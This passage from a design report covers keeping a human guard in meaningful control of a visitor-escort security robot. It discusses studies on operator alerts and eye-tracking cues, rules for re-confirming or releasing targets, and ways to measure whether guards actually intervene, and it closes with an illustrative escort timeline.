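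Most of that second gain may not come from the alerts, because automatic tracking without them already produced 81.4% usable video, though in shorter missions. Kline and colleagues report no false-alarm rate and acknowledge that recordings can't show whether earlier action would have kept the animals calm. The test shows there would often be time for a warning, but not that a busy person would notice it and respond.

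A lobby version of the interface could turn yellow when someone who resembles the visitor comes close, and red when the robot loses the visitor. An adjustable alert threshold would help because the lobby is more crowded on a conference morning than on a quiet Sunday. But a tired guard could also use it to silence the alerts, so the log should record every change to the threshold.

An alert can also depend on what the operator has already seen. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) put an eye tracker in front of the main screen in a simulated command centre. Twenty-five people, mostly students with military training, used three drones to protect a convoy. A message or a blinking red box appeared only when something important changed and the participant didn't look at it within three seconds, which limited clutter on the screen.

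Overall, participants scored significantly higher with the aid (p = 0.013) on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. But the improvement appeared only among those who did the session without the aid first. Those who began with the aid scored about the same in both sessions.

Practice and the aid may have helped by similar amounts. People who got the aid second would then benefit from both at once, while for the others the two gains would cancel out. Alternatively, the aid may help only people who already know the task. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

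The aid didn't significantly change how long participants took to make their first decision after an interruption. When the researchers asked afterwards, 88% said they hadn't noticed the cues. This suggests the cues weren't annoying, but it makes it harder to explain how they helped. Someone looking away from the screen also can't see the cues, so the researchers are now testing sound. One drawback for guards is that an employer's device records where they look all day.

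### When the robot may have the wrong person

If the robot loses the visitor and then finds a possible match, it should stop and ask the guard to choose again unless the match is clear. The guard's first tap applied only to the visitor and doesn't extend to whoever the software later takes for the visitor. The robot should show the original picture when it asks.

Asking the operator to confirm the target every time the robot loses sight of it would be unworkable in a crowd. A designer could have the robot ask only when it loses the target for more than a few seconds or when two people match the target almost equally well. The robot would still sometimes switch to the wrong person without asking, so the right limit depends on how much harm a mistake could do, and a warehouse cart can ask less often than a security robot.

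Releasing a target should take one quick action, with no menu or confirmation prompt. The guard may press the button by accident, but designating the visitor again takes only a few seconds. (A robot carrying a patient's oxygen needs more protection against accidental release.) In FleetScape, the operator can recall all the drones at any time. A release must also leave the robot without a target, because the button would be useless if the robot immediately locked onto the next person in view.

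A designation should also expire. Otherwise, a guard who goes off shift could leave a robot following somebody all afternoon. An escort could end at the meeting-room door, after ten minutes, or when the visitor leaves the building, whichever comes first. Hsu and colleagues propose comparable limits for AI programs in banks, including access that runs out after a set time and assurances that lapse when the program leaves its approved setting. They haven't tested these limits, and nothing in their draft concerns robots. The main drawback is that a designation could expire at a bad moment, though a warning a minute beforehand would reduce that risk.

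If the robot loses its link to the guard, it should hold its position or return to base. Xu and colleagues' simulated drones do one or the other if they have a critical fault, such as losing their GPS position, while the pilot is busy with another drone. The right choice depends on the place, because a waiting robot might block a fire exit and a hovering drone will run out of battery. A designer might let the robot continue for a few seconds with a visitor it can see clearly. But if it loses that visitor while disconnected, the lock should end, because nobody can confirm a replacement. The Pentagon's 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons.

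### Measuring whether the guard is in charge

A company that has built all of this still needs to find out whether its guards are making real choices. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they catch errors planted as a test. If the logs show people accepting proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the system by how it works in practice, not how its designers configured it. A lobby robot whose guard approves everything would then move from rung 3 of the ladder to at least rung 4.

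| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds from the proposal to the answer | A long time may mean that the guard was away from the desk |
| Rejection rate | Share of proposals the guard refuses or changes | Very accurate software should get few refusals |
| Planted errors | Share of deliberately wrong proposals the guard refuses | Guards may learn to recognise them |
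| Success in stopping | Share of drills in which the robot halts before reaching the wrong person | Guards do better when they expect a drill |

Planted errors are probably the most informative of these, because the manager knows the right answer in advance. The system has to intercept each one, so that a guard who approves it doesn't send the robot after a stranger. Collecting enough of them also takes time. At one per shift, 20 take about a month, and if a guard catches 16 of the 20, the true catch rate could still be from about 58% to 92% (95% Wilson interval).

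A stop button only helps if the robot is far enough from the person to stop in time. If a guard takes 1.5 seconds to react, the link adds a half-second delay and the robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, it travels 2.4 metres before it begins to brake. A robot heading for the wrong person from 2 metres away would reach them before braking.

How much control guards say they feel may have little to do with how well they intervene. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured both in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic in a car that steered partly by itself. In every automated trial, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash.

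The researchers timed each driver's response from the start of the faulty manoeuvre. They also counted takeovers and measured how strongly the driver and the automation steered against each other. After every trial, drivers rated how much control they had, how responsible they felt and how well the car had understood them.

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between behaviour and ratings, and the data confirmed one. Drivers who had to fight the steering more felt less understood by the car, which followed a prerecorded path regardless of what they wanted. Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because the sample was small and came from one university, but the results are still a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone.

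The same method would work for a guard in a simulated lobby. The researcher would silently move the outline from the visitor to somebody else, time how long the guard takes to stop the robot, and ask how much in control the guard felt. Unlike in the driving study, the errors should be rare and come without warning, because people who expect a failure watch more closely.

### From designation to release

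Under these rules, the escort from the beginning of the report might go as follows. The times and settings are illustrative, and none of the studies above tested the whole sequence.

1. **10:02:00.** The receptionist calls to say that a visitor in a grey coat needs an escort to the meeting room. The guard looks at plain video and taps the visitor at the desk. The log saves the tap and the picture.
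2. **10:02:04.** The screen shows a live close-up of the person the robot has outlined, next to the picture the guard tapped, with the words "Escort to meeting room". The guard sees that they match and presses "yes". The robot sets off, with a designation that lasts ten minutes.
3. **10:03:10.** Two people push a trolley between the robot and the visitor. The status changes from "following" to "estimating" and the indicator turns yellow. The robot slows down.
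4. **10:03:13.** The visitor hasn't reappeared, so the robot stops. The indicator turns red and chimes once.
5. **10:03:18.** The software finds somebody in a grey coat who scores just above its threshold. The robot stays where it is, and the screen shows this person beside the original picture and asks, "Is this the visitor?"
6. **10:03:23.** The guard notices that this person has shorter hair and a different bag, and presses "no". The software excludes them from further suggestions during this escort.
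7. **10:03:28.** The guard spots the visitor near the lifts, now carrying the coat over one arm. The software hasn't suggested them, so the guard taps them on the video, checks the new close-up and presses "yes". This is a new designation, and the ten minutes start again.
8. **10:05:40.** The visitor reaches the meeting room. The guard presses the release button once, and the robot returns to its patrol without a target.
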